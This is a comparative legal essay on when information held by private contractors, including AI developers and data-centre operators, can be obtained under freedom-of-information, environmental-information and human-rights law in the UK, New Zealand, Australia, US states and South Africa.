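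A contractor can hold information on an authority's behalf even if the authority has not used its right to request it, as in a case the ICO describes. Capita, an outsourcing company, assessed claimants for a disability benefit in Northern Ireland, and somebody asked the government department responsible for data on Capita's audits of those assessments. The contract did not require Capita to send the department these data, but an appendix let the department make "reasonable requests for information". The Commissioner therefore decided that Capita held the data on the department's behalf, and added that such a finding is more likely the closer the service is to the authority's core function. In *Forsham*, the US Supreme Court decided that an unused right of access was not enough.

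Without such a right, requesters tend to lose. Peterborough City Council hired Serco to provide several services, including procurement, and a requester asked for the number, job descriptions and salary bands of the staff who did the procurement work. The contract left staffing to Serco and gave the council only figures such as the number of days worked. The Commissioner found that Serco held the staffing information for itself.

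Information held by subcontractors is harder still to obtain. The First-tier Tribunal's *Andrew Peter McCartney v The Information Commissioner* (2025) concerned parking penalties at a hospital in Coventry. A private company provided the hospital's services under a long-term finance deal, and a parking firm further down the chain issued the penalties. McCartney asked the hospital trust how many penalties the firm had issued over 28 months and how much money drivers still owed. The trust tried to get the figures, but the subcontractors refused. The tribunal dismissed the appeal because the contract documents required a staffed car park, open 24 hours a day, but contained nothing about penalties. However, it accepted that the trust might hold records about a duty that the contract imposed, such as following health service guidance on parking.

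Contractors also keep records to protect themselves. Hasan's *When is information "held" under FOI?* describes a request to Sheffield City Council for legal advice about a property development. The council had deleted its own files under its retention policy, but its outside lawyers still had 28 boxes. In February 2025 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that these were the law firm's own records, kept in case of a claim against it. An authority can therefore stop holding information by deleting its copy, even though its contractor still has one.

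First-tier rulings and the Commissioner's decisions don't bind later tribunals, so similar cases could be decided differently. Still, they suggest that a contractor's file usually counts as the authority's if the authority can call for it, or if the contractor uses it to show that it has done what the authority pays for. Whoever drafts the contract therefore has a lot of influence over what the public can see. The ICO warns authorities not to define the information they hold so narrowly that they exclude material that should reasonably be in scope. It also recommends the government's model contract for services worth £20 million or more, which has a standard clause on information requests.

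### The Commissioner's 2019 report on outsourcing

In January 2019 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, asked for a clearer law. According to the News Media Association's *Information Commissioner Calls For Urgent Action To Bring Contractors Under Scope Of* (2019), Denham's report, *Outsourcing Oversight?*, put government spending on outside suppliers at £284 billion a year. It also cited a YouGov survey in which only 23 per cent of the public thought that information about these companies' activities was accessible, though public belief is weak evidence of how much contractors disclose. PublicTechnology's *ICO calls for outsourcers to adhere to FOI rules* (2019) reported that private organisations opened 86 per cent of the 169 children's homes that opened in 2017–18.

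Denham wanted ministers to use their existing power to designate contractors as public authorities for their public work where a contract's scale, length or importance justified it. She also wanted ministers to designate more bodies with public functions, such as housing associations, and Parliament to amend section 3 to clarify what contract information an authority holds. She recommended that the government be required to report on which bodies the law covers, and that the Environmental Information Regulations, a parallel set of access rules, include a similar designation power. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted a further recommendation for a full review of the rules on publishing contract information.

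The government accepted almost none of this. In a reply dated 24 April, Smith (2019), a Cabinet Office minister, promised to report to Parliament on the law's coverage every two years, but turned down the full review and the change to the environmental rules, and did not commit to designating anyone. Smith was mainly concerned about the burden on small firms, charities and social enterprises. A government-appointed commission had also concluded in 2016 that extending the Act directly to private companies would be "burdensome and unnecessary". On section 3, Smith replied that the official code of practice already recommended listing the information held for the authority in an annex to the contract. Smith also pointed to the government's plan to publish three performance indicators for each of its most important contracts.

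The worry about small firms is a weak answer to Denham, because her test would have let ministers pick out only the largest or most important contracts. Smith's reliance on the code of practice is more reasonable, but the code helps requesters only when officials follow it before they sign a contract. When Judge Stout decided *Farfan* seven years later, section 3(2) still had the wording that Denham had wanted Parliament to clarify.

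### The rules in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982 avoids most of this argument over contract terms. Under section 2(5), a department is treated as holding any information that its independent contractor holds "in [their] capacity as such contractor", whether or not the department has a right to see it. The New Zealand Ombudsman's case note *Information generated under Labtests contract held by Ministry of Health* quotes this provision. As its title indicates, the Ministry held the information generated under the contract, which was for COVID-19 testing.

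In an older case that is closer to cloud computing, New Zealand's intellectual property office had hired a company to store and retrieve its records, and it told a requester to get the information from the company. In *Request for information held by contractor*, the New Zealand Ombudsman decided that the department held the records and could not refuse the request on the ground that they were publicly available elsewhere. In the Ombudsman's *Request for information held by Needs Assessment and Service Co-ordination agencies*, the Ministry of Health tried to avoid the rule by arguing that the organisations it pays to assess disabled people's needs were not independent contractors.

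Section 6C of Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires an agency to take contractual measures to ensure that it receives documents held by a contractor or subcontractor when someone requests them. The duty applies only to contracts under which a company provides services on an agency's behalf to people outside government. The documents must relate to the performance of the contract, which excludes papers about how the parties came to sign it. If the contractor fails to hand over a document, the agency may refuse the request once it has taken all reasonable steps to get it.

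If these rules had applied to the councils and the hospital trust, they would have affected the British cases differently. Visser would have won more easily under either the Australian or the New Zealand rule. Under New Zealand's rule, the tribunal would not have needed to study Fusion's fee, because Fusion kept the register as the council's contractor. Under Australia's, the council would have needed a contract clause entitling it to the register.

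The Peterborough request would probably have succeeded in New Zealand, at least for the number of staff and their job descriptions, though Serco could have argued that it held the salary bands as an employer. Australia's section 6C would probably not have helped the requester, because Serco provided its procurement service to the council and not to the public.

Australia's rule is more useful for the hospital car park because drivers are members of the public, section 6C covers subcontractors, and the penalties arose from running the car park. Under it, the trust would have had to secure a right to the figures from every company in the chain, and the subcontractors could not simply have refused. New Zealand's rule might have made no difference, because the trust had not engaged the parking firm itself.

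### Prompt logs, usage reports and incident notes

Suppose a ministry contracts directly with an AI developer for a cloud service. Staff upload documents and type prompts, and the developer logs each prompt and reply. The developer sends the ministry a monthly usage report and bills it by volume. Then a fault lets some officials see another team's documents. The developer's engineers write notes on the cause, and the company sends the ministry a one-page account. A journalist then requests the logs, the usage reports and everything about the incident.

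In Britain the ministry almost certainly holds the logs if they are stored in cloud space that it leases. If they are on the developer's own servers, there is still a strong argument that the ministry holds them, because its staff wrote the prompts for government work and the developer stores them as part of a service to the ministry. The argument is stronger if the contract lets the ministry view or export the logs. A developer may also keep a separate copy to detect misuse of its models, and because the ministry cannot see that copy, it looks more like the Sheffield lawyers' boxes.

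The right covers information held when the request arrives. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, a journalist who requests them on day 31 cannot get them. The ICO holds authorities responsible for how contractors manage information held on their behalf, so a ministry that agrees to a short deletion period also limits how long the public can request the logs.

The ministry holds the usage reports because it has received them. The journalist may also want the data behind them, such as which teams used the service and how often. The billing arrangement helps show that the developer holds those data on the ministry's behalf, since it needs them to justify its invoices, much as Fusion needed the register to support its figures. With a flat fee and no usage targets, the developer could more easily argue that it keeps the data for itself.

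The ministry also holds the one-page account of the incident. *Farfan* makes it hard to argue otherwise, because Stout was sceptical that an authority could hold correspondence solely on behalf of its sender. The engineers' notes are the developer's unless the contract gives the ministry some right to ask for them. A general clause like the one in Capita's contract might be enough, particularly if the service supports one of the ministry's main functions.

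The journalist would get more under New Zealand's rule, because the developer holds the logs, the usage data and the notes on the ministry's incident as the ministry's contractor. This is probably also true of the copy it keeps to detect misuse. The developer would have a better argument for withholding notes on a fault that affected every customer, because it could say that it wrote them as the maker of the product.

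The journalist would probably get less under Australia's Act, because the tool serves only officials. The journalist would have to rely on the ordinary rule for documents in an agency's possession, which covers the reports and the one-page account but may not cover logs on the developer's servers. If the tool answered the public's questions about benefits, section 6C would apply, and the ministry would need a contract clause covering all material about the tool's performance.

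A ministry may buy a model through a large cloud provider instead of contracting directly with the developer, in which case the developer is a subcontractor at best. In one case the ICO describes, someone asked the body that built the London Olympic venues for information about turf laid by a subcontractor. The Commissioner found that the body did not hold the information, because its main contract gave it no access to the subcontractor's information. A ministry that buys AI this way needs a clause giving it access to the developer's information as well as the cloud provider's.

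### The AI Security Institute and ARIA

The AI Security Institute is part of DSIT and has no separate legal identity, so a request to the institute is a request to DSIT. DSIT holds the institute's test results, its notes and the reports that developers send to the institute, although many exemptions may apply.

The information an authority holds could include a model. Under ICO's *Information you hold for the purposes of FOIA*, one factor that counts towards holding information is using it for the authority's own purposes, while merely storing it for someone else counts against. If a developer put a copy of its model on the institute's computers for testing, DSIT would probably hold the weights, because the institute would be using them for its own work. DSIT would then need an exemption to keep them secret.

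Files that stay with the developer are much harder to get. The three British memoranda aren't binding, so there is no fee to justify and no enforceable right of access, the two things that decided the Southwark and Capita cases. The developer therefore holds its own safety tests for itself. It is less clear whether it holds its log of the prompts that institute staff typed on DSIT's behalf, and the same question arises for CAISI's testers. But this would be difficult to show unless the institute had arranged for the developer to keep the log.

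The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is also a public body, but UK FOIA doesn't cover it because Parliament left it off the Act's list of public authorities when it created the agency in 2022. ARIA funds high-risk research, including Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation meant to move quickly. DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer requests under US FOIA, so the comparison doesn't support their argument.

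The "on behalf of" rule covers only information held for a public authority, and ARIA is not one under the Freedom of Information Act. A company's files on an ARIA project therefore stay outside the Act, even if the contract gives ARIA every right to see them. A requester can ask DSIT, which oversees ARIA, for its correspondence with the agency and any reports it has received. If ARIA doesn't pass on a project's results, DSIT will probably have nothing to disclose about them.

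## Tests in American states for private bodies that do public work

US states have their own public-records laws, which cover state and local government. Courts in several states ask whether a private body does the work of a public one, whereas UK FOIA relies on a list of covered bodies. If it does, the private body may have to disclose its own records. Federal courts have rarely accepted that argument since *Forsham*.

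### Connecticut's four factors and Florida's nine

The town of Woodstock in Connecticut had no public high school, so it paid for its teenagers to attend Woodstock Academy, a private school that the state legislature chartered in 1802. Some local taxpayers asked to see the academy's financial records. The academy replied that it was a private corporation, run by trustees whom its former students elected. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of Woodstock Academy v. Freedom of Information Commission* (1980), the court ruled for the taxpayers. It borrowed four questions from lower federal courts, and they became known as the functional-equivalent test:

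1. whether the body performs a governmental function;
2. how much of its funding comes from government;
3. how far government is involved in its work or regulates it;
4. whether government created it.

Woodstock Academy met all four factors. It provided the town's public secondary education, towns paid for 95 per cent of its running costs, the state board of education certified it, and a statute had created it. The court wanted judges to apply the factors case by case and look at what a body does rather than its official label. The state has since written the test into its FOI statute (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020).

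Florida's statute covers private businesses "acting on behalf of any public agency" but gives no test for when a business is doing so. In *News and Sun-Sentinel Co. v. Schwab, Twitty & Hanser Architectural Group, Inc.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court approved a list of nine factors. Four match Connecticut's. The other five are whether public and private money are mixed, whether the work takes place on public property, whether the work is an integral part of the agency's decision-making, whether the agency has a substantial financial interest in the business, and for whose benefit the business operates. The list isn't exhaustive, and no factor is decisive on its own.

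### Rulings that opened a private body's files

Cherokee Children & Family Services was a non-profit corporation in the Memphis area that screened families applying for subsidised child care and helped them find an approved provider. A local newspaper asked for records of its rents, consulting fees, travel costs and payments to directors. Cherokee was legally an independent contractor, and the lower courts had held that it was not a government agency. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Cherokee Children & Family Services, Inc.* (2002), the Tennessee Supreme Court decided that the contractor label should not matter, because otherwise a department could escape the records law by contracting out its work.

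The court adopted Connecticut's approach but called the function a body performs the "cornerstone" of the test. State staff had previously done Cherokee's work, over 99 per cent of its funding was public, and the state could audit it. The court found that these facts outweighed Cherokee's private incorporation and the contract clauses denying that it was the state's agent. All of its records became open because it had no business apart from the state contracts. The court also warned that a company does not open its records "merely by doing business with" government.

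Public money mattered much less in Pennsylvania. In 1985 Lackawanna County set up a public authority to own a stadium. The authority ran the stadium and its minor-league baseball team until 2006, then handed both to a private manager and later to SWB Yankees LLC, a joint venture that included the New York Yankees. The company paid the authority a third of its net income or $125,000 each year, whichever was greater. When a reporter, Gretchen Wintermantel, asked for the bids that caterers had submitted to the company, the authority said it didn't have them.

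Pennsylvania law treats a contractor's record as the agency's own if the contractor performs a "governmental function" for the agency and the record directly relates to that function. In *SWB Yankees LLC v. Wintermantel* (2012), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied this test to bids held by a company that ran a baseball stadium for a public authority. The company argued that baseball was not a governmental function, but the court pointed out that the state also runs liquor stores and a lottery. It held that the bids were public records because the authority existed to run a stadium and had delegated that job to the company. Routine service contracts would not have the same effect, because the delegated task must be "non-ancillary", a term the court admitted was ambiguous.

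Vermont's case involved a much weightier public duty, providing all medical care to the state's prisoners. Between 2010 and 2015 the state paid Wellpath, a company that works in prisons in several states, more than $91 million to do this. The Human Rights Defense Center, a non-profit, asked Wellpath for records of lawsuits and settlements over that care. The trial judge applied the functional-equivalent test and ruled for Wellpath, reasoning that health care is not a governmental function.

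In *Human Rights Defense Center v. Correct Care Solutions, LLC* (2021), the Vermont Supreme Court reversed that decision because it thought the judge should have considered health care for prisoners, which the US Constitution obliges the state to provide, and not health care in general. The court did not decide whether Vermont uses the functional-equivalent test, because the state's statute already covers any "instrumentality" of the state. It held that Wellpath was an instrumentality because the company carried out the whole of a "fundamental and uniquely governmental obligation". The court added that a lesser duty or a less complete delegation might lead to a different result. In *Human Rights Defense Center v. Centurion of Vermont LLC*, a Vermont Superior Court judge later applied the ruling to the company that took over the prison contract.

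### Rulings that kept the files closed

Florida's nine factors come from a case that the requester lost. In April 1990 a reporter asked a firm of architects for its files on several school buildings in Palm Beach County. The Florida Supreme Court held that the firm was not acting on the school board's behalf. The board had not created the firm, did not control its professional judgement, and had kept all decisions about its schools for itself. It paid the firm ordinary fees. The court also reasoned that the architects worked to be paid and not to provide a public service, which would weigh against disclosure for almost any company. Justice Overton, dissenting, could not see how the architects differed from a recruitment consultancy whose records the same court had opened in 1980. That firm had evaluated candidates to run Jacksonville's public electricity authority.

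Texas's test is based on money. Its law covers any organisation, or part of one, that is "supported in whole or in part by public funds". The Greater Houston Partnership promotes business in the Houston region for about 2,100 member companies, and the city paid it for consulting, marketing and events. A resident, Jim Jenkins, asked for a list of every cheque the partnership had written in 2007. The state's attorney general and two lower courts sided with Jenkins, partly because the partnership and the city shared the aim of economic growth.

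In *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. The city's payments made up less than 8 per cent of the partnership's revenue. The court held that "supported" means sustained, so the law covers only a body that could not do the same work without public money. It reasoned that, on a looser reading, a paper supplier with hundreds of customers would become a governmental body by selling to a single state office. The dissent objected that the court's reading removed the words "in part" from the statute. The majority replied that those words might describe a division sustained by government contracts within a much larger company.

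The Ohio Supreme Court's ruling in *State ex rel. Oriana House, Inc. v. Montgomery* (2006) is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Oriana House, a private non-profit corporation, ran a correctional facility for Summit County and received about 88 per cent of its 2001 income from public sources. The state auditor, who was investigating its transactions, asked for personnel files and financial records. The court adopted Connecticut's four factors but presumed that private bodies fall outside the law unless the requester shows otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence".

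The court accepted that running prisons is a governmental function and that Oriana's public funding was significant. But no government body had created Oriana or controlled its daily operations, so Oriana won by four votes to three. Chief Justice Moyer argued in dissent that the lack of control counted against Oriana. The judges responsible for the facility had let Oriana run it without any rules, and Oriana's president had also served as the facility's director. Moyer's view seems better, because under the majority's approach an agency can help keep a contractor's files closed by not supervising it.

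### What separates the two groups

Whether the public body handed over its job explains five of the six rulings. Cherokee, Wellpath and the baseball company each took over a public body's job and lost, while the architects and the Houston partnership won because they sold services to public bodies that kept the job. The exception is Oriana House, which won even though it took over a whole correctional facility.

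Dependence on public money is a less reliable guide. It decided the Texas case because the statute there is about money, but Oriana received far more public money than the baseball company, which paid the authority. Inside Investigator's *Despite high level of state funding, BHCA is not subject to FOIA* reported a similar example in Connecticut, where BHCA falls outside the state's law despite heavy state funding. Money may still affect how much a requester can see. Tennessee's court opened all of Cherokee's records because the company did only state work, whereas Pennsylvania's statute covers only records that directly relate to the delegated function.

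### Two AI contracts, factor by factor

Suppose a state buys a general-purpose chatbot, which its staff use to draft letters and summarise documents. Under a second contract, another developer's system decides who qualifies for a child-care subsidy, a job state caseworkers used to do. The system reads each application, applies the department's rules and sends the applicant an answer, and the department audits a sample of the decisions. Both developers have many other customers. The table applies Florida's nine factors to the two contracts. An asterisk marks the four factors that Connecticut also uses.

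| Factor | Chatbot for state staff | Subsidy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding* | Against: ordinary fees | Against for the whole company, but for coverage if a separate unit lives on the contract |
| Mixed public and private money | Against | Against |
| Work on public property | Against: the model runs in a private data centre | Against, for the same reason |
| Part of the agency's decision-making | Against: staff make the decisions | For: the system makes them |
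| Governmental function* | Against | For: caseworkers did this work before |
| Agency involvement or control* | Against: standard product and terms | For: the department writes the rules and audits the results |
| Created by government* | Against | Against |
| Agency's financial interest in the company | Against | Against |
| For whose benefit the company works | Against: it sells for profit | Unclear: it works for profit, but does a public job |

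The chatbot vendor is in much the same position as the paper supplier, so a requester would do better to ask the state for records the vendor keeps for it. Texas law treats information that a company maintains for a governmental body as public information if that body owns it or "has a right of access to it". Under *Forsham*, a right of access is not enough in federal law. A Texas agency whose contract lets it export the chatbot logs would therefore probably have to answer a request for them.

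More factors count against covering the second developer than for it, but those in favour carry the most weight. Tennessee's courts would probably cover it, because its work is nearly identical to Cherokee's. They might open only its files on the subsidy, since unlike Cherokee it has plenty of other business. The result should be similar in Pennsylvania, because deciding who gets a subsidy is not merely ancillary to running one. Error rates and decision logs directly relate to that function, but notes on how the developer trained its general model probably don't. Florida's courts would probably also cover the developer, unless they gave the profit motive a lot of weight.

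The outcome in Vermont is harder to predict because the state has no constitutional duty to subsidise child care. In Texas the developer would probably not be covered unless it had set up a division that depended on public contracts. It would probably not be covered in Ohio either, because its funding and creation both count against coverage and the requester has to overcome a presumption against it.

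These answers could change if the developer only supplied the software and caseworkers ran it. The developer would then look more like an ordinary supplier, even if the caseworkers accepted nearly every recommendation. The department would hold the records of the decisions, but the developer's own tests of the system would probably stay private. If the developer assessed each application itself, a caseworker's signature would not necessarily exempt it from disclosure, since the records of Florida's recruitment consultants were public even though the consultants did not make the final appointment.

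### Unpredictable tests and easy escapes

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance whether such tests apply to them. In *New York Times Co. v. PHH Mental Health Services* (1993), a contractor faced the problem of "simply not knowing whether the law was applicable to it". The law did apply, but the Florida Supreme Court approved a decision that the company did not have to pay the newspaper's legal fees, because it had refused the request reasonably and in good faith. This uncertainty can therefore leave requesters paying their own legal fees even when the law applies.

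Similar work can also lead to different results in different states. Florida opened the files of its recruitment consultancy. When requesters sought résumés and cover letters held by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the Tennessee Court of Appeals (2017) considered whether the association was the functional equivalent of an agency. The requesters lost, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

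Moyer complained that the Ohio majority gave no guidance on how to balance the factors, and wanted the legislature to define the terms. In Vermont, Wellpath pointed out that the records law did not specify what a private company should charge for copies, who should hear appeals or when the company could throw records away. The Vermont Supreme Court called these concerns "well-taken" but left them to the legislature.

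A fixed rule would be clearer but easier to avoid. Tennessee's Court of Appeals applied one in 1990, when it held that the records law did not cover the corporation running Memphis's city hospital because the legislature had not established it. The court reached this result despite the corporation's public function, funding and oversight. Until the Cherokee ruling replaced that rule, a city could keep a hospital's records from the public by putting a private corporation in charge.

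Texas's test has a similar weakness. While the Houston case was in the courts, the Texas Association of Broadcasters quoted Watler, who supported the older and broader test, as warning that without that test outsourced government functions "could be exempt from public scrutiny". A small non-profit that does a city's work may need the city's money to survive, but a large AI developer doing the same work almost certainly won't. The Texas test therefore favours the kind of company most likely to win an AI contract.

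A lower Pennsylvania court held that every government contract carries out a governmental function, because "the government always acts as the government". The state's Supreme Court thought this too broad, partly because of the burden it would place on contractors.

Some legislatures have taken a middle course and listed the documents that a contractor must disclose. Ohio makes public the financial records that non-profits keep on money spent under government service contracts, although this would not cover a for-profit developer. In *Friedmann v. Corrections Corporation of America* (2009), the Tennessee Court of Appeals held that a private prison company was the functional equivalent of a state agency, but that a statute on prison contracting limited the public to the documents it listed. Under such rules a company knows what it will have to disclose, but the public cannot get anything the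 drafters did not list.

### New York's Empire AI

Empire AI is a consortium of public and private research institutions in New York that share computing power for AI research. It is neither a vendor nor a contractor. The state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) applies to state and local government agencies (Grygiel, *Open Government Guide*), and it is unclear whether the law covers the consortium itself. The case would be mixed under Connecticut's factors. The state launched Empire AI and put public money into it, but providing a shared computer for academics is less obviously a governmental function than running a town's only high school.

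The safer approach is to ask a member that FOIL covers, such as the State University of New York (SUNY). FOIL defines records as information an agency possesses, according to a summary in New York Appellate Digest, so the consortium's agreements can be requested from SUNY if it has copies. Feathers (2024) took this approach in *Empire AI agreements*, asking in June 2024 for the project's proposal and budget, along with SUNY's agreements with the other members and with vendors. The private universities in the consortium have no such duty to disclose their own records.

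It is difficult to find out how SUNY handles requests like this one. When a watchdog group asked state agencies for their logs of FOIL requests, SUNY said it had none, according to Reinvent Albany's *Listening to FOIL 2026* (2026). Unlike the federal government, New York does not track how well its agencies comply.

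## Public-function rules in human-rights, environmental and constitutional law

Courts outside the American states also place public duties on private bodies because of the work they do, but those duties often do not concern records. Environmental law and South African law can require a company to hand over documents. British human-rights law and the US Constitution mostly impose other duties, such as respecting privacy or giving people a fair hearing.

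To compare these rules, suppose a developer has two government contracts. Under the first, it tests other companies' models for dangerous capabilities and reports the results to a regulator. Under the second, its system reads intercepted messages for an intelligence service and flags people for investigation.

### Environmental information and "special powers"

Britain's Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which remain in force after Brexit, implement an EU directive that itself implements the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty. The regulations go beyond UK FOIA's list of bodies to cover anyone who "carries out functions of public administration". They also cover a body that a public authority controls, if the body provides public services relating to the environment.

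Fish Legal, a group that takes legal action on behalf of anglers, asked privatised English water companies for information about matters such as sewer overflows. The companies refused, arguing that they were private. ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers, reports in its summary *Fish Legal v. Information Commissioner* that the companies eventually disclosed the information, but that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the legal question anyway. In December 2013 the court held that a private company performs public administrative functions if the law entrusts it with services of public interest and, for that purpose, gives it special powers beyond those that private people normally have in their dealings with one another.

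The case then returned to the Upper Tribunal, which decided in 2015 that the companies were public authorities because their powers gave them a "practical advantage relative to the rules of private law". For example, a landowner can sue a trespasser, but a water company can make a byelaw that turns trespass into a crime. The companies could also buy land compulsorily and ban the use of hosepipes.

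The tribunal also considered whether the state controlled the companies. A public authority controls a body if it can exert decisive influence that leaves the body no genuine autonomy in how it provides its environmental services. Regulators supervised the companies strictly, but the tribunal thought this fell short of control and said few commercial enterprises would meet the test. An AI developer that follows a ministry's specifications would probably not meet it either.

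The two tests also differ in how much a company must disclose. A company with special powers must disclose all the environmental information it holds, while a controlled company need only disclose environmental information that relates to the public service. Neither has to disclose other kinds of information. In the ICO's *Thames Water Limited* (2026), the Commissioner decided that the company did not have to give a requester its agreements with a council about collecting water charges, because they were not environmental information.

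The Upper Tribunal limited the doctrine in *Information Commissioner v Poplar Housing and Regeneration Community Association* (2020). Poplar, a housing association in east London, owned about 9,000 homes, many of which it had taken over from the local council. A requester had asked for a list of its empty properties and the costs of redeveloping two sites. The Commissioner argued that Poplar's statutory powers, such as the power to seek injunctions against antisocial behaviour, were themselves evidence that the law had entrusted it with a public service.

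Mrs Justice Farbey disagreed, holding that entrustment and special powers are separate conditions and that national law must provide for both. Neither Poplar's contracts with the council nor its registration with a regulator made it an administrative authority. The Commissioner warned that this reading would let outsourcing shrink the public's access to information, but Farbey replied that outsourcing policy was not a matter for the tribunal. She also said she would not have counted Poplar's powers as special, because they only made up for restrictions that other landlords did not face.

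The Upper Tribunal has since applied the doctrine to the company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in Somerset. Fish Legal asked NNB Generation Company, a subsidiary of the French energy company EDF, about measures to protect fish, and the company refused to treat the request as one to a public authority. In *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd v Information Commissioner and Fish Legal* (2026), Judge Edward Jacobs ruled against the company. Its electricity licence and its development consent order, a form of planning approval for major projects, gave it powers to buy land compulsorily, dig up streets and make harbour byelaws.

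The company argued that it had permission to build a power station but no duty to do so, and that it had obtained its powers simply by applying for them. Jacobs thought neither point mattered. The company also warned that the tribunal's approach to entrustment would cover the holders of 140 consent orders and more than 550 generation licences. Jacobs replied that a holder would also need special powers, and that if many companies met the whole definition, "so be it". The company had until 16 August 2026 to seek permission to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Hinkley Point C subsidiary must comply with environmental information rules, UTT rules*.

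The imaginary developer looks more like Poplar than like the nuclear company, because its only link to public work is a contract. Its access to intercepted messages is an advantage that private law would not give it, but the legal power to intercept belongs to the intelligence service. The developer's position would change if a statute let it demand other companies' models for testing. In a partial precedent from farming, a tribunal held that the Soil Association's certification subsidiary was subject to the environmental rules, as the blog Information Rights and Wrongs reported. Even then, a requester could obtain only environmental information, such as how much electricity the tests used, and not whether the models passed.

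### Data centres built with state help

The environmental rules are more useful for finding out about the buildings where AI models run. In January 2026 the UK Government's *The Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) allowed data centres to use the national planning system that approved Hinkley Point C. *Data Centres* (Stuart, 2026) reports that ministers had directed three projects into it by July. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published a further direction, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026), on 4 December. A direction only lets a project apply for a consent order, but the order can include the power to buy land compulsorily.

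An operator that obtained this power would have the kind of special power that counted against the nuclear company. It would be harder to show that the law had entrusted the operator with a service of public interest. The operator could say that it sells computing to private customers. A requester could answer that the nuclear company also operates commercially, and that the government treats data centres as a national need. The government has designated data centres critical national infrastructure, and HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the national interest requires 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The requester seems to have the better argument, but no tribunal appears to have decided the point for a data centre.

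Other forms of state support would probably not bring a developer under these rules. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper energy (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*), but these benefits do not give an operator legal powers over anybody. Coverage could also be limited to a subsidiary, as at Hinkley Point, if the developer puts the consent order in the name of a company that exists only to build the site.

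A requester can ask the council for information about a data centre that has ordinary planning permission. Hertsmere Borough Council refused a request about a data centre in South Mimms, first on cost grounds under UK FOIA and then as "manifestly unreasonable" under the environmental rules. The ICO (2026) rejected the second refusal and ordered a fresh response. A requester may also be able to ask the electricity network company. The ICO's *Scottish Power UK PLC* (2025) treated the company's network business as a public authority in a case about a planned power connection between England and Scotland.

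EU law has moved in the other direction. Since 2024, operators of data centres with an IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts have had to report figures such as energy and water use to a European database. The public sees only national and EU totals, because the rules require the Commission and member states to keep each site's figures confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that this clause matched a proposal from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope almost word for word. The Commission denied copying it verbatim, according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*.

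Microsoft had argued that site-level figures would show competitors where demand was growing and help attackers choose targets. These are plausible reasons to withhold some figures, but not obviously a site's annual water use. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, written by barristers, points out that the EU's court requires authorities to weigh secrecy against the public interest case by case. The body that oversees the Aarhus Convention has criticised Slovakia for declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential. The clause therefore looks vulnerable, but until somebody overturns it, national authorities can cite it to refuse disclosure. One researcher, Papaevangelou, has asked the Commission for anonymised figures instead.

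### The UK Human Rights Act

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act also covers a private body if some of its functions are "of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. When the bill was before Parliament, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, gave the example of Railtrack, the company that then owned the railway network. He said the Act would cover its safety regulation but not its property development.

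The leading case is *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007). The council had a statutory duty to arrange care for YL, an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. It placed her in a home run by Southern Cross, a private company, and paid most of the fees. When the company tried to make her leave after a dispute with her family, she relied on her right to respect for her home. The House of Lords, then the highest court, had to decide whether the company was performing a public function.

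The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that Southern Cross, a private care-home company, was not performing a public function. The majority distinguished the council's duty to arrange care from the company's business of providing it. Southern Cross worked for profit, under private contracts, and had no special legal powers over its residents. Lord Scott thought the answer might be different if managers had statutory powers to restrain or confine people. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale, dissenting, started from the state's responsibility for people who cannot look after themselves. Hale also gave weight to the public funding of the care, the public interest in its being provided, and its close connection with the values that human rights protect.

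Parliament reversed the result in 2008, but only for certain kinds of care. Under the current rule, in the Care Act 2014, a registered care provider performs a public function when a council arranges or pays for the care. The general test did not change, so the majority's reasoning still applies to companies in other fields, including AI.

Even a company that the Human Rights Act covers does not have to answer requests from the public. Only a victim of a breach can sue under the Act, and a victim may sometimes obtain information. In *Roche v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain should have given a former soldier an effective way to find out about the risks of the mustard and nerve gas tests he had taken part in during the 1960s. Journalists and campaigners have had less success in the British courts. In *Kennedy v Charity Commission* (2014), most of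 the UK Supreme Court thought that the right to freedom of expression did not include a right to obtain information from a public authority. The European court took a more generous view in 2016.

There is a good argument that the developer performs a public function under the intelligence contract, since its system depends on the state's power to intercept messages and can lead to someone being investigated. A person whom the system wrongly flagged might have a privacy claim, but they might never learn of the error. The testing contract is closer to *YL* while the regulator makes the decisions, and closer to Railtrack if the developer's verdict decides whether a model can be sold. The most likely claimant would then be the company whose model failed, which would want the test results for its own use and might not publish them.

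The authority's own duties may help the public more. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its duty to consider equality when it used facial-recognition software on crowds, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. An authority that buys AI may therefore have to obtain information from the developer to meet its own obligations, and once it holds that information, the public can request it.

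### South Africa

South Africa's Constitution treats a body as an organ of state if it exercises a public power or performs a public function under legislation. In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay social grants nationwide for five years. AllPay, a losing bidder, challenged the award, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the award was unlawful. Because millions of people needed their grants, the court could not simply end the contract.

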